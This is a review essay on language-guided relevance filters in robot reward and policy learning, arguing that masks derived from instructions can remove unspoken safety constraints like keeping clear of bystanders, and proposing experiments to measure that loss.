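# Learned relevance filters and the side effects a robot should avoid

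## What a relevance filter does and what counts as a side effect

A relevance filter is a program that picks out the parts of a robot's surroundings that bear on its current task and makes the robot ignore the rest. Several recent filters rely on a language model, which takes a short instruction and a description or picture of the scene and returns the objects relevant to the task. Robots with such filters can learn from fewer examples and cope better with clutter. But an instruction rarely mentions everything that matters in a room, so the robot may ignore a person, laptop or vase that the instruction leaves out. The filters therefore raise an older problem in AI safety, which is how to keep a machine from doing incidental damage while it carries out its task.

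Suppose a robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person, and the user says "Stay away from the laptop." *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses this scene to study how a robot can learn what a user wants from a few demonstrations and a sentence. The robot works from a state, a list of 19 numbers that describes the robot and its surroundings at one moment. Three numbers give the gripper's position, nine give its orientation, three each give the positions of the person and the laptop, and one gives the height of the table.

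A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. A reward function gives every state a score, and a route's total is the sum of the scores along it. The robot tries to find the route with the highest total, so anything the reward function leaves out doesn't affect its choice.

Writing a good reward function by hand is hard. The user would have to decide, for instance, how many extra seconds of travel to accept for ten centimeters of clearance. In inverse reinforcement learning, a person instead demonstrates the behavior, often by physically guiding the robot's arm, and a program works out a reward function under which that behavior scores well.

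### Why a few demonstrations fit many reward functions

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) identified a basic difficulty with this approach, which they called degeneracy. Any observed behavior is optimal under many different reward functions, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviors equally good. In 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch noted that even perfect information about optimal behavior does not identify the reward, and they studied what kinds of variety in the demonstrations, such as sufficiently different environments, would resolve the ambiguity.

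In the mug scene, the user guides the arm in a curve around the laptop. The curve fits a wish to avoid the laptop. It also fits a wish to stay close to the person, or simply a taste for curved paths. A little arithmetic shows why the data cannot decide. Suppose the laptop and the person are at opposite ends of the table, and in every demonstration each centimeter the mug gains on the laptop brings it a centimeter closer to the person. The two distances then always add up to the same number, *c*. Let the reward be *a* times the distance from the laptop, minus *b* times the distance from the person. Substituting one distance for the other gives

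(*a* + *b*) × distance from the laptop − *bc*,

where *bc* is a constant and affects no comparison between states. The demonstrations can fix the sum *a* + *b* and nothing more. A program that puts all the weight on *a* has learned what the user meant, while one that puts it all on *b* has learned to bring the mug to the person, and the two fit the data equally well. The difference comes out only when the person moves to the laptop's end of the table and the second reward function pulls the mug toward the laptop. A pattern like this, which happens to fit the demonstrations but is not what the person meant, is a spurious correlation.

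Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, produced the effect deliberately. They point out that dragging an arm away from a laptop also takes it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, any of which could be the reason for the correction. They placed a cup, which the robot had no need to avoid, beside the laptop and trained four models on corrections to the arm's motion. All four heavily penalized the area where the laptop and cup had first stood, rather than learning that the laptop was what mattered. When the researchers instead moved the laptop and kept the arm's motion fixed, one of the four models came close to the right answer. The researchers generated the corrections themselves, so the experiment shows that the ambiguity is real but gives little evidence of how often ordinary users would cause it.

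A relevance filter addresses this ambiguity by using the instruction, which names the laptop. A language model can turn the instruction into a relevance mask, a list of ones and zeros marking which parts of the state matter. For "Stay away from the laptop," a correct mask in the scheme of Hwang and colleagues has six ones, for the positions of the gripper and the laptop, and thirteen zeros. Because the person's position is masked out, *b* must be zero, which rules out the wrong explanation. Their method needed up to 4.7 times less data than one that used the instruction without a mask. This saves the people giving demonstrations considerable time, and it is partly a safety benefit, because a robot that has mistaken the person for the point of the task is unsafe.

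However, three of the thirteen zeros belong to the person, and nine belong to the gripper's orientation, which determines whether the mug is upright.

### Input filters and reward filters

When a relevance filter assigns a person a zero, the effect depends on where the filter sits in the system. An input filter removes parts of the scene before the policy receives them, so the robot does not detect the person. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), for example, sets every pixel to zero except those of the objects that a language model selects. A reward filter leaves the state unchanged but makes the reward independent of parts of it, so the robot may still detect the person, but the person's state does not affect the reward. Masked IRL is a reward filter, because its training penalizes the reward function for changing when only the masked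 entries change.

Input filters have produced large gains on tasks where clutter is the main obstacle. Zhang, Memmel and colleagues (2025), in *PEEK*, black out the camera image except for small squares around the points that a vision-language model marks as relevant. Their system also draws a suggested path on the image. Over 535 trials on real robots, it multiplied the success rates of existing policies by 2 to 3.5. For one policy trained only in simulation the factor was 41.4, so its success rate without help was at most about 2.4%. Song, Kodagoda and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation*, replace distracting objects in the image with background. With 18 similar-looking objects on the table, a simulated robot put a spoon on a towel in 77.5% of attempts, against 43.0% without the filter. On a second task,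 putting a carrot on a plate, the filter lowered the success rate. Song and colleagues suspect that the policy had been using the surrounding objects as landmarks.

How these systems define relevance matters more for safety than their success rates do. To label their training videos, Zhang and colleagues track a grid of points through each video and count as relevant those that move significantly, since these belong to the arm or to the objects it handles. A vase that every demonstrator carefully avoids is therefore labeled irrelevant, because their care kept it from moving. Song and colleagues' method protects the robot and the objects named in the instruction and removes objects from a set of distractor categories, but it computes the masks only once, on the first frame. A hand that reached into a painted-over area halfway through the task would presumably disappear behind the stored background,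 though the researchers did not test this.

An input filter and a reward filter fail in different ways. If an input filter removes people from camera images, the policy receives the same image whether or not a person is present, so the robot moves the same way in both cases. Further training on the filtered images cannot change this. A reward-filtered robot still has the person's coordinates, but two routes that differ only in how close they come to the person get the same score. This can cause harm when the routes also differ in something the reward does count. Suppose one route passes 30 centimeters from the laptop and well clear of the person, and another passes 35 centimeters from the laptop and through the space where the person's head is. A reward that counts only distance from the laptop gives the second route a higher score.

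Input filters and reward filters need different repairs. For an input filter, the first step is to restore the missing information. Peng and colleagues mention giving the policy the original view along with the filtered one, which they call more conservative. *RoboMP-DINOv2* (2026) describes an image encoder that uses masks to point a policy toward the relevant regions without deleting any pixels. Neither measure helps with a reward filter, because no information is missing. Instead, the reward needs a term for the person, or a separate program has to use the person's coordinates to correct the robot's commands. A robot with an input filter may need both kinds of repair, since restoring the person to the policy's input doesn't by itself make the robot keep away.

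Liao, Holladay and colleagues (2026), in *LENS*, show how much depends on this design choice. In their system a language model prunes the objects it considers irrelevant, and the same pruning has three different consequences in three kinds of controller:

| Controller | What happens to a pruned object |
|---|---|
| Task and motion planner | The robot may not move it, but the planner still checks for collisions with it |
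| Model-based controller for pushing objects | The controller leaves it out of the contact calculations |
| Vision-language-action model, which turns images and an instruction directly into arm movements | The system paints it out of the camera image |

The planner therefore treats an unmentioned vase as an obstacle, while the vision-language-action model doesn't see it at all. Filtering did improve that model's success rate in simulation, which clutter had cut from 0.85 to 0.5 and pruning raised to 0.69. With the planner and the pushing controller, the language model can revise its selection, but only after a timeout or an error code, so a push that breaks the vase and still reaches its goal doesn't prompt a revision.

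### Side effects and background constraints

A side effect is a change the robot causes that its task did not call for. If the task is to move a mug, coffee spilled on a person's sleeve is a side effect, but the mug's new position is not. Harmless changes such as a shifted napkin are also side effects, although only the harmful ones matter here.

In *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) took Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being and asked, among other things, how an agent should resolve a conflict between its goals and the need to avoid harm. Most later work on side effects starts from the formulation in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If knocking the vase over is even slightly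 quicker, the robot will probably do it, because a reward function that covers one aspect of the environment implicitly gives no weight to the others.

Amodei and colleagues argue that a penalty for breaking the vase is not enough, because the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to identify every possible disruption in advance. They suggest that the designer should have asked for something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment." In a footnote, they connect the difficulty with the frame problem, an old puzzle about how a reasoner can handle everything an action leaves unchanged. They treat side effects as a general problem for two reasons. Side effects are likely to be bad on average, since the existing state of a room tends to reflect what people want. They are also similar from task to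 task; for example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over the furniture.

The second reason leads to the idea of a background constraint, something people expect a robot to respect in every task and so seldom say. Not hitting anyone is the clearest example. Whether a concern belongs to the background depends on what the user says. "Stay away from the laptop" makes the laptop part of the task. If the user says only "Bring me the mug," the laptop still needs protection, but nothing in the instruction indicates this. Robots are now tested on such cases. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, includes the harmless instruction "Close the microwave" in a scene where a cat is in the door's path.

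Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, trace side effects to models that ignore parts of the environment, and regard some incompleteness as inevitable. A relevance filter deliberately adds more. It may also discard evidence the robot already had. The person who guides the arm around the laptop also keeps the mug upright and away from people's faces, so the demonstrations contain traces of background constraints that the instruction leaves out. In the data, these habits look just like spurious correlations because the instruction mentions neither, so a mask derived from the instruction alone removes both.

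### Why people leave the constraints unsaid

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that the omission in the user's instruction is normal rather than careless, drawing on what economists and lawyers know about contracts. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every circumstance, and writing one is routinely impossible. Even a contract that looks complete, such as one for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200, does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

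Several of the reasons contracts are incomplete also apply to the mug. People cannot think of every contingency, and the user may not have imagined that someone would lean across the table. Thinking and drafting take time and effort, and reciting a full list of precautions would take longer than carrying the mug. Some requirements are hard to describe exactly. A user can reasonably want the robot not to startle anyone, for example, but it is hard to turn that into a number. Parties to a contract also sometimes leave gaps on purpose because they expect to renegotiate, much as a user may expect to correct the robot later, though this works poorly when the robot's first mistake scalds someone.

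Human contracts work despite the gaps because they include implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield replace the robot in the vase example with a hired worker who is paid for each box she moves and whose contract does not mention vases. The worker walks around the vase anyway because she knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or her reputation, or feel ashamed. "Get coffee" is likewise at least two tasks, getting the coffee and not harming the people in the break room.

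The comparison has limits, some of which the two authors acknowledge. A robot does not fear for its reputation, and external penalties are hard to transfer to a machine. The authors propose that a robot should instead predict which actions a community would judge wrongful and count those against its reward. This is a conjecture and a research program, and no experiment has tested it. They also warn against treating the implied terms as fixed. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured patients urgently need, breaking the vase may be right, so even a complete list of protected objects would sometimes give the wrong answer.

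A relevance mask built from the instruction alone treats an unmentioned object as irrelevant. But when people talk with each other, they often leave out a point because it seems too obvious to say, so the most important constraints are among the least likely to appear in an instruction. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) call the things a person cares about but has not told the robot "unmentioned attributes," and they consider listing them all intractable.

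A robot with an incomplete reward function would give no weight to many of these attributes even without a filter. So the first question is whether filtering by relevance causes robots to miss unmentioned harms that they would otherwise have avoided. The second is whether a robot can respect background constraints when nobody can list them.

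## Experiments on instruction-derived masks

Researchers could settle whether a relevance filter causes harm by training the same robot with and without the filter and counting how often each version damages something nobody mentioned. Instruction-derived masks were instead developed to learn what a user asks for from as few demonstrations as possible, and experiments show that they do this well. The details of the method also show how strongly a mask can suppress caution that the demonstrations contain, although the published scores do not measure this loss.

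### How Masked IRL turns a sentence into a mask

Masked IRL, the reward filter from the mug scene, gets its masks from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model released in 2024. Hwang and colleagues' prompt describes the scene, names each of the 19 numbers in the state and gives the user's instruction. The model has to go through the numbers one at a time, explain whether the robot needs to pay attention to each, and return a list in which 0 means "ignore" and 1 means "attend." The prompt includes some advice on geometry, for instance to use horizontal distance for a bulky object such as a person. It includes no question about what the robot might damage. In the printed sample answer, the mask is 0 for all three numbers that give the person's position.

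The mask then affects training through the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Masked IRL adds two losses together. The first, which is standard in inverse reinforcement learning, is based on a model in which the demonstrator usually, but not always, picks good routes, so the probability of a route grows exponentially with its total reward. Minimizing this loss means finding the reward function that makes the demonstrated routes most probable.

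The second is the masking loss. The program takes a state from a demonstration, adds a random number between 0 and 1 to one of the entries that the mask marks 0, and measures how much the reward changes. It does this for every masked entry and every state along the route:

masking loss = average over demonstrations of Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − *m*ⱼ) × |*r*(*s*⁽ʲ⁾) − *r*(*s*)|

Here *m*ⱼ is the mask's value for entry *j*, *r*(*s*) is the reward of state *s* under the given instruction, and *s*⁽ʲ⁾ is the same state with noise added to entry *j*. For a relevant entry, 1 − *m*ⱼ is zero, so only masked entries contribute. The complete loss is

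total loss = demonstration loss + λ × masking loss,

where λ sets how much the mask counts against the demonstrations. Hwang and colleagues used a λ of 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot.

Implicit masking penalizes the reward function for using a masked entry. The simpler alternative, explicit masking, sets masked entries to zero before the reward function receives them. If the language model wrongly masks the laptop, explicit masking removes the laptop's position altogether, and no number of demonstrations can restore it. With masks from the language model, explicit masking did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. Implicit masking did better because strong evidence in the demonstrations can in principle outweigh the penalty, which also makes it potentially safer.

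Masked IRL uses masks only during training. The trained reward function takes the instruction and the state as input, and has learned which state entries to disregard for which instructions. An engineer who notices that the robot ignores people therefore has no mask to edit in the trained system, but can either change the training masks and retrain or add a separate term for people to the reward.

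### Clarifying vague instructions

People often give incomplete instructions, such as "Stay away" without naming an object, or just "Table." For these cases, Hwang and colleagues have a second model, GPT-5, compare the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points before the mask is generated. They borrowed this comparison from earlier work on contrasting demonstrations with a robot's default behavior. The model receives each route as 21 time steps of 19 numbers and must infer which object explains the difference. If the arm rises well above the table where the shortest path would pass just over it, "Stay away" becomes "Stay away from the table." In tests with six simple preferences, the model's suggestions included the correct reading 76.4% of the time.

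MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details*, an article from the researchers' own university, presents the method as a way to handle crucial things that users leave out. Its example is a robot that fetches a snack from the kitchen and may not know to avoid bumping into a laptop. However, the clarifying step recovers only missing pieces of the instruction. The prompt requires the model to keep the exact wording of the command and return one or two commands. The model can therefore supply the missing object in "Stay away," but it cannot add "and keep clear of my face" to "Stay close to the table." Nor does "Bring me a snack" have a gap that the laptop could fill. The article also mentions a detail that the mask would score 0, which is whether a user was leaning on the table during the demonstration. That detail may not matter to the task, but someone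 leaning on a table is easier for a robot arm to hit.

Hwang and colleagues checked the masks against a correct mask, which they derived from the simulated user's true wishes. Precision is the share of kept entries that are truly relevant, and recall is the share of relevant entries that the mask keeps.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Vague, then clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 |
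| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 |

Judging by these figures, clarifying a vague instruction makes the mask drop more of the scene. If six of the 19 entries are relevant, as in the laptop example, a mask with average precision and recall keeps about ten entries for a vague instruction, nearly five of them irrelevant. After clarification it keeps between seven and eight, about two of them irrelevant. Recall also fell slightly, by little more than the margin of error.

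The extra objects in a mask don't help the robot learn the user's preference, but some of them may be useful for safety. "Stay away" could refer to the table, the laptop or the person, so a model given only those words has reason to keep all three. Once the model interprets the instruction as referring to the laptop, it no longer has a reason to keep the person.

### An illustration of how a mask can remove caution

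The following example is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from the experiments. A user guides the arm around a laptop and, out of habit, keeps the mug away from a person as well. From the demonstrations alone, the program arrives at

reward = 1.0 × distance to laptop + 0.4 × distance to person,

with distances in meters. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the two distances are themselves entries in the state and that each route needs only one score, taken at its closest approach.

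The user mentions only the laptop, so the mask assigns 0 to the distance to the person. During training, the program adds noise to that distance, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. The distance has a weight of 0.4 in the reward, so the noise shifts the reward by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 on average. With λ at 10, the penalty is 2.0 for each state. The program can avoid this penalty by lowering the weight to zero.

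| Route | Distance to laptop | Distance to person | Reward before masking | Reward after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 m | 0.05 m | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.45 m | 0.60 m | 0.69 | 0.45 |

Masking changes the robot's preferred route from B to A, which passes five centimeters farther from the laptop but nearly touches the person.

The demonstrations could in principle keep the 0.4 from disappearing, since a reward function without it makes the user's routes look less probable. In this simple case, raising the weight on the person slightly above zero reduces the demonstration loss in proportion to the user's extra clearance, meaning how much farther from the person the user keeps the mug than the program would otherwise expect. The same change raises the masking penalty in proportion to λ/2. If training averages both losses over the demonstrations, the weight therefore stays at zero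 unless the extra clearance averages more than λ/2 meters. This threshold is 5 meters at the λ used in simulation, which no demonstration at a table can provide, and half a meter at the λ used on the real robot, which a very careful user might manage. The real reward function is a neural network that works with coordinates, so these thresholds do not carry over exactly, but they suggest that λ largely determines whether demonstrations can override an implicit mask.

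The example assumes that the program learned something true about the user from the demonstrations. The masking loss would apply the same penalty if the program had instead learned a false attraction to the person, as in the case where the laptop and the person are at opposite ends of the table, but then the penalty would remove a danger.

### What the experiments measured

Hwang and colleagues simulated users with exactly specified preferences. Each user gives a weight of plus one, minus one or zero to each of five features: the mug's distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the mug's orientation. Leaving out the user who cares about nothing, there are 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences. The instruction names the features with nonzero weights. The researchers generated routes by randomly bending shortest paths in 20 arrangements of the objects, with 10 pairs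 of start and end points for each arrangement.

The reward functions were trained on 40 preferences, briefly fine-tuned on 30 others, and then tested on new routes. The main measure was the win rate, which is how often the learned reward function and the user's true reward give the higher score to the same one of two routes. Masked IRL matched or beat a method that used the same instructions without a mask, and did well with as few as five demonstrations per preference. In these tests, it used 4.7 times less data than the unmasked method, while explicit masking needed up to 33% more demonstrations than Masked IRL.

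In the real-robot experiment, two experts guided the arm by hand to give 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. The researchers also measured regret, the difference in true reward between the best available route and the one the learned reward function picks. Compared with the unmasked method, regret was 59.4% lower with perfect masks and 44.8% lower with masks from the language model. This is good evidence that masks help a robot follow instructions, including those about safety. For the instruction "Stay close to the table surface and away from the human's face," Hwang and colleagues report on their project page that the unmasked method often fails to satisfy both parts, while Masked IRL keeps a safe distance from the face.

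In an earlier workshop paper, *Masked Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Language Conditioned Reward Learning*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and Bobu trained a separate reward function for each preference. They found that masking helped most when the true reward contained a single feature, and helped less as the number of features rose toward five. They call this the desired behavior, since a user who cares about everything leaves nothing to mask. But real users probably never care about only one feature. Someone who says "Stay away from the laptop" also wants the coffee to stay in the mug and the mug to stay away from people's heads. If the experiment had counted these wishes, the user's true reward would have contained more features, and masking would have helped less.

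### Why the scores cannot register unmentioned harm

In these experiments, any feature the instruction leaves out has a weight of exactly zero in the user's true reward. Hwang and colleagues write that zero weights "indicate irrelevance." A simulated user who mentions only the laptop therefore doesn't care whether the mug passes one meter or one centimeter from a person's face. This makes sense for studying how well a program recovers arbitrary preferences, which these are. By a simple count, 135 of the 242 preferences reward the robot for bringing the mug closer to the person, the person's face or both.

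It also means that none of the measures can detect harm to someone the instruction leaves out. Most of them count caution as a mistake:

| Measure | What happens if the robot is careful around an unmentioned person |
|---|---|
| Win rate | Falls whenever the caution changes which of two routes the robot prefers |
| Regret | Rises whenever the robot gives up some of what the user asked for to protect the person |
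| Reward variance, measured by adding noise to the irrelevant entries | Rises, because the reward responds to the person's position |
| Mask precision | Falls, because the mask keeps entries that the instruction does not call for |

In the illustration above, the careful robot that takes route B has a regret of 0.05, and the robot that nearly touches the person has a regret of zero. Hwang and colleagues report that Masked IRL had the lowest reward variance on the real robot, which shows that the training works as intended. When the instruction doesn't mention the person, the same result also means that the reward responds less to the person's position.

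Better language models would not solve this. The perfect mask, which the researchers derive directly from the true weights, removes the person whenever the instruction leaves the person out. GPT-4o is old by now, and a newer model would probably make fewer mistakes by the researchers' standard, so its masks would be closer to the perfect one. It would protect the person only if someone changed the question in the prompt, or if the model kept the person in the mask despite the question.

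### The missing test

A first version of the missing test would leave the trained reward functions alone and change only the scoring. The robot would still use each one, with or without a mask, to choose a route for every instruction. The score would then include a penalty whenever the mug came within, say, 20 centimeters of the person, whether or not the instruction mentioned anyone. The clearest cases would be the 26 simulated preferences that give zero weight to both the person and the face, since in all the others the instruction concerns the person.

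Re-scoring would show how often masked and unmasked robots endanger someone. It could not fully show how much caution the mask removes, because the simulated users were indifferent to the person in these 26 cases, so their demonstrations contained no caution to learn. A stronger experiment would train new reward functions on demonstrations from users who always respect the standing cost but never mention it. The unmasked robot could then learn their caution, and the difference in near misses would measure how much of that caution the mask removed.

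The outcome is hard to predict because it may depend on the number of demonstrations. An unmasked robot trained on two or three might learn a false attraction to the person, in which case masking would make it safer. With fifty, it would be more likely to learn the users' real caution, and masking would do harm. Both possibilities matter in practice because the main appeal of masks is that they work with few demonstrations.

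Either version would take little effort, because Hwang and colleagues have published their code, including the routes, the simulated preferences and the scripts for training and evaluation. The real-robot data would be useful too. Judging by the name of the preference file, that experiment used all 50 preferences that involve one or two features. Eighteen of them involve neither the person nor the face. The people who guided the arm in those 18 cases presumably still avoided hitting anyone, so their demonstrations may contain the unspoken caution that the simulation lacks.

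### Signs that masks keep more than the instruction names

Some evidence suggests that masks are less harmful in practice than the illustration implies. Even with clear instructions, precision was only 0.789, so about a fifth of the entries the language model kept were unnecessary by the researchers' standard. If common sense often leads the model to keep the person's position, the robot may remain careful without being asked.

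The published averages do not show which extra entries the masks kept, and many may not help protect a bystander. For example, "Stay close to the table" requires only the heights of the gripper and the table. A mask that also keeps the gripper's two horizontal coordinates has two extra entries, but neither gives the person's position. The researchers could use their existing masks to count the extra entries for each object, which would show how many describe the person.

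The project page of Hwang and colleagues has a more direct example. When the robot followed the instruction about the table surface and the person's face, it also kept the cup upright, which the instruction did not ask for. A strict mask would have marked the cup's orientation 0. The language model may have marked it relevant anyway, or the demonstrations may have outweighed the penalty, which was ten times weaker on the real robot than in simulation. The reward function may also have played no part. The robot picks its route from a set of candidate motions, and if the cup stays upright in most of them, it will usually stay upright in the one the robot picks. A single example is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but it shows that the robot need not spill the coffee when the ideal mask marks the cup's orientation 0.

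### Language-guided abstraction, an earlier input filter

Peng and colleagues tested the same idea in 2024 with an input filter called language-guided abstraction. Their system turns the camera image into a list of objects with their colors and positions. GPT-4 then selects the types of object and the colors that are relevant to the instruction, and the system produces an image that shows only the matching objects. The robot learns from demonstrations to act on this reduced image. In simulated tasks with 29 types of object and 81 colors and textures, policies trained on the reduced image needed fewer demonstrations than policies trained on the full image. They also performed better when the researchers changed the objects' textures or added a distracting object.

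In one group of tasks, the robot has to sweep a block across the table while avoiding an obstacle. One instruction is "Sweep the block without touching the pan," and the other names a line instead of the pan. Both instructions name the thing to avoid, so the tasks show that a filter can keep an obstacle when the user mentions it. They don't address the worry about unmentioned harm, because they don't test whether GPT-4 would have kept the pan if the instruction had been "Sweep the block."

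The wording of the prompt makes this doubtful. For each type of object, the researchers ask GPT-4 whether "the target object" could be of that type. A vase beside the target is not a candidate, so a correct answer excludes it. They also define a good abstraction as one that contains everything necessary for the task and as little else as possible, so by their definition keeping the vase makes the abstraction worse.

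Peng and colleagues built a version in which a person reviews GPT-4's choices and can add or remove items. They recommend it for high-stakes decisions, although it performed about as well as the automatic version in their tests. The study did not use human review to catch missing hazards. The instructions told the 18 participants to specify what properties the target object can have, and the form they edited listed possible types and colors for the object the robot would move. A participant who worried about a nearby vase had no suitable place to enter it. For human review to protect bystanders, the form would also need a place to list what the robot should watch out for.

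In the tests with changed textures and added distractors, the more conservative variant, which keeps the original image, also did better than a policy trained without the filter. So at least on these tasks, filtering helped even without hiding the rest of the scene. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to repair an input filter, but the demonstrations came from a program that performed the task correctly, in scenes with nothing fragile to protect. In a footnote, the researchers suggest replacing the yes-or-no mask with a map of costs that could mark areas to avoid. Such a map could represent a vase as irrelevant to the goal but still off limits, which a yes-or-no mask can't do.

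The team also ran the system on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, which fetched fruit and threw away drinks after one demonstration of each task. To save time, the robot planned its whole sequence of actions from the first image, so the policy would have missed anyone who stepped into the robot's path later, even without a filter.

### Masks learned without language

A robot can also learn a mask from demonstrations alone. *TransMASK* (Parekh, Culbertson and Losey, 2026) starts from the observation that if a demonstrator ignores something, changing it should not change the demonstrator's actions. Its input filter multiplies the state by a square table of learned weights before passing it to the policy. The weights in each row have a fixed total, so one entry of the state can gain weight only if others lose it. Training only rewards the policy for reproducing the demonstrated actions,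 so entries that help to predict those actions gain weight, and the weights on the others shrink toward zero.

In three simulated tasks with four distracting objects on the table, the masks put most of the weight on the robot, the target object and the goal, and little on the background and the table. On a real arm, the researchers trained policies for picking up a block, stacking toy bricks and scooping from a bowl, with 20 to 25 demonstrations each. These policies succeeded more often than the alternatives when the scene stayed the same, and in most comparisons when a white sheet covered the table.

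This approach has an advantage over instruction-derived masks for harms that the instructions don't mention. If a demonstrator swerves whenever a person's hand comes near, the hand's position helps predict the swerve, so training favors keeping it in the mask even though nobody stated the rule. An instruction-derived mask would treat the swerve as noise.

But the hand has to come near during the demonstrations. If the person always stands well back, or the vase is always in the same spot, that position predicts nothing and loses its weight. Parekh and colleagues also deliberately keep the mask constant across states, arguing that the structure of a task determines what is relevant to it. A constant mask suits the color of a table better than it suits a bystander, who is irrelevant most of the time but becomes the most important thing in the room when they reach across the table.

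The experiments do not test such cases. Parekh and colleagues assume that the expert's actions do not depend on the irrelevant parts of the scene, and they treat clutter as a source of spurious correlations "rather than an obstruction to manipulation." They score each policy by whether it completes the task. They also warn that with few demonstrations, the mask may keep irrelevant features that happen to correlate with the actions. With rare hazards, the mask seems just as likely to drop relevant features, since twenty demonstrations may not contain a single moment when the hazard mattered.

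### How newer input filters are scored

The evaluations of the newer input filters, which work with large vision-language-action models, have the same gap. Song and colleagues build their filter on the view that an instruction "already specifies which objects matter." Their main comparison used 19,200 simulated attempts, with up to 18 distracting objects on the table. They report how often the robot completed the task, but not how often it hit an object that the filter had painted out. Liao and colleagues had a real arm pick up toy fruit from a cluttered table and drop it into a bowl. The arm succeeded in 18 of 40 attempts with their filter and 2 of 40 without it. They also count only successes, so an attempt would count as a success even if the arm knocked over a hidden object on the way to the bowl.

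Despite the size of these gains, designers may not have to choose between competence and awareness of the surroundings. On a simulated block-stacking task, Zhang and colleagues measured separately how much their system's masks and its drawn path contribute. Using both raised the success rate by 40.1 percentage points, which was 20.8 points better than masks alone but only 7.9 points better than the path alone. So the path, which hides none of the surroundings, provided about 32 of the 40 points by itself. The experiment tested only one policy on one task, but it suggests that some systems could stop hiding objects and keep most of the improvement.

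*RoboPRO* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, is a suitable test for input filters. It uses simulated scenes with obstacles such as staplers, bottles, plant pots and trophies, placed where the arm passes in a standard demonstration so that the task requires "active avoidance rather than mere visual filtering." A policy succeeds only if it handles the target object without touching the obstacles or furniture. A filter that painted a plant pot out of the image would make the target easier to find but also make the arm more likely to hit the pot, and the score would reflect both effects. Because the obstacles are all objects, the benchmark would not show what happens when a filter removes a person.

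## What can be proved about ignoring part of the world

No published experiment has counted how often a mask leads a robot to harm something the instruction leaves out, but some consequences of masking follow from the mathematics alone. Suppose that a reward filter works perfectly. Split each state into *x*, the entries that the mask keeps, and *y*, the entries that it drops. Under a perfect filter,

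*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*′) for every *x*, *y* and *y*′,

so the reward depends on *x* alone. A route's total is then *r*(*x*₁) + *r*(*x*₂) + … + *r*(*x*ₜ), and *y* appears nowhere in the sum. Two routes with the same *x* at every step get the same total, whatever happens to *y*. If *y* describes a vase, a route that leaves the vase standing ties with one that smashes it.

Any gain in *x*, however small, breaks the tie. In the example of the box and the vase from Amodei and colleagues, the robot will knock over the vase if doing so scores slightly higher, however valuable the vase is. The robot gains nothing from breaking the vase itself, so it will go around if that scores slightly higher.

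Masked objects can still matter as obstacles. If hitting a heavy plant pot would stall the arm, the pot's position affects which values of *x* the robot can reach, and a planner that has this position will steer around the pot. The robot is then careful with an object to the extent that it gets in the way, which has little to do with how much people care about it. A sleeve or a thin glass hardly slows an arm, so the planner has little reason to avoid either. With an input filter, the policy doesn't even have the pot's position.

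Real training only approximates a perfect filter. Masked IRL computes its masking loss only at states from the demonstrations and slightly shifted copies of them. Suppose the trained reward still changes by up to 0.01 per state when *y* changes. Over a route of 21 steps, the masked entries can then shift the total by at most 0.21, which may decide a close choice in favor of either the better or the worse route. If the person stands far from any position in the demonstrations, the loss does not limit this remaining influence.

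### When it is safe to merge states

Ignoring *y* amounts to treating all states with the same *x* as a single state. Computer scientists call this state abstraction, and Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought the many versions of it into one framework. An MDP, or Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state, a reward function and a discount factor for later rewards. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarize the framework's five kinds of abstraction, which differ in what states must have in common before a program may merge them:

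| What merged states must share | Is the best policy for the merged problem also best for the original one? |
|---|---|
| The rewards and transition probabilities of every action | Yes |
| The long-run value of every action, under every policy | Yes |
| The long-run value of every action, under the best policy | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes |
| The best action only | Not always |

The condition in the first row is also called bisimulation, as the survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) explains. Two real situations are rarely identical in any of these respects, so *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) proves limits on how much value a program can lose by merging states that are only nearly equivalent.

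All these guarantees depend on the reward function. Suppose the reward counts only the distance to the laptop, and the vase is too light to obstruct the arm. Merging the states "vase intact" and "vase broken" then passes the strictest test in the table, so the merge is harmless under that reward. The user's true reward gives the two states different values, so none of the four safe kinds of abstraction allows the merge under it. The approximate version allows it only with a possible loss at least as large as the value of the vase. The theory therefore gives a condition for a safe mask, but nobody can check it without the true reward, and a language model that judges relevance to the instruction is checking it against a different reward.

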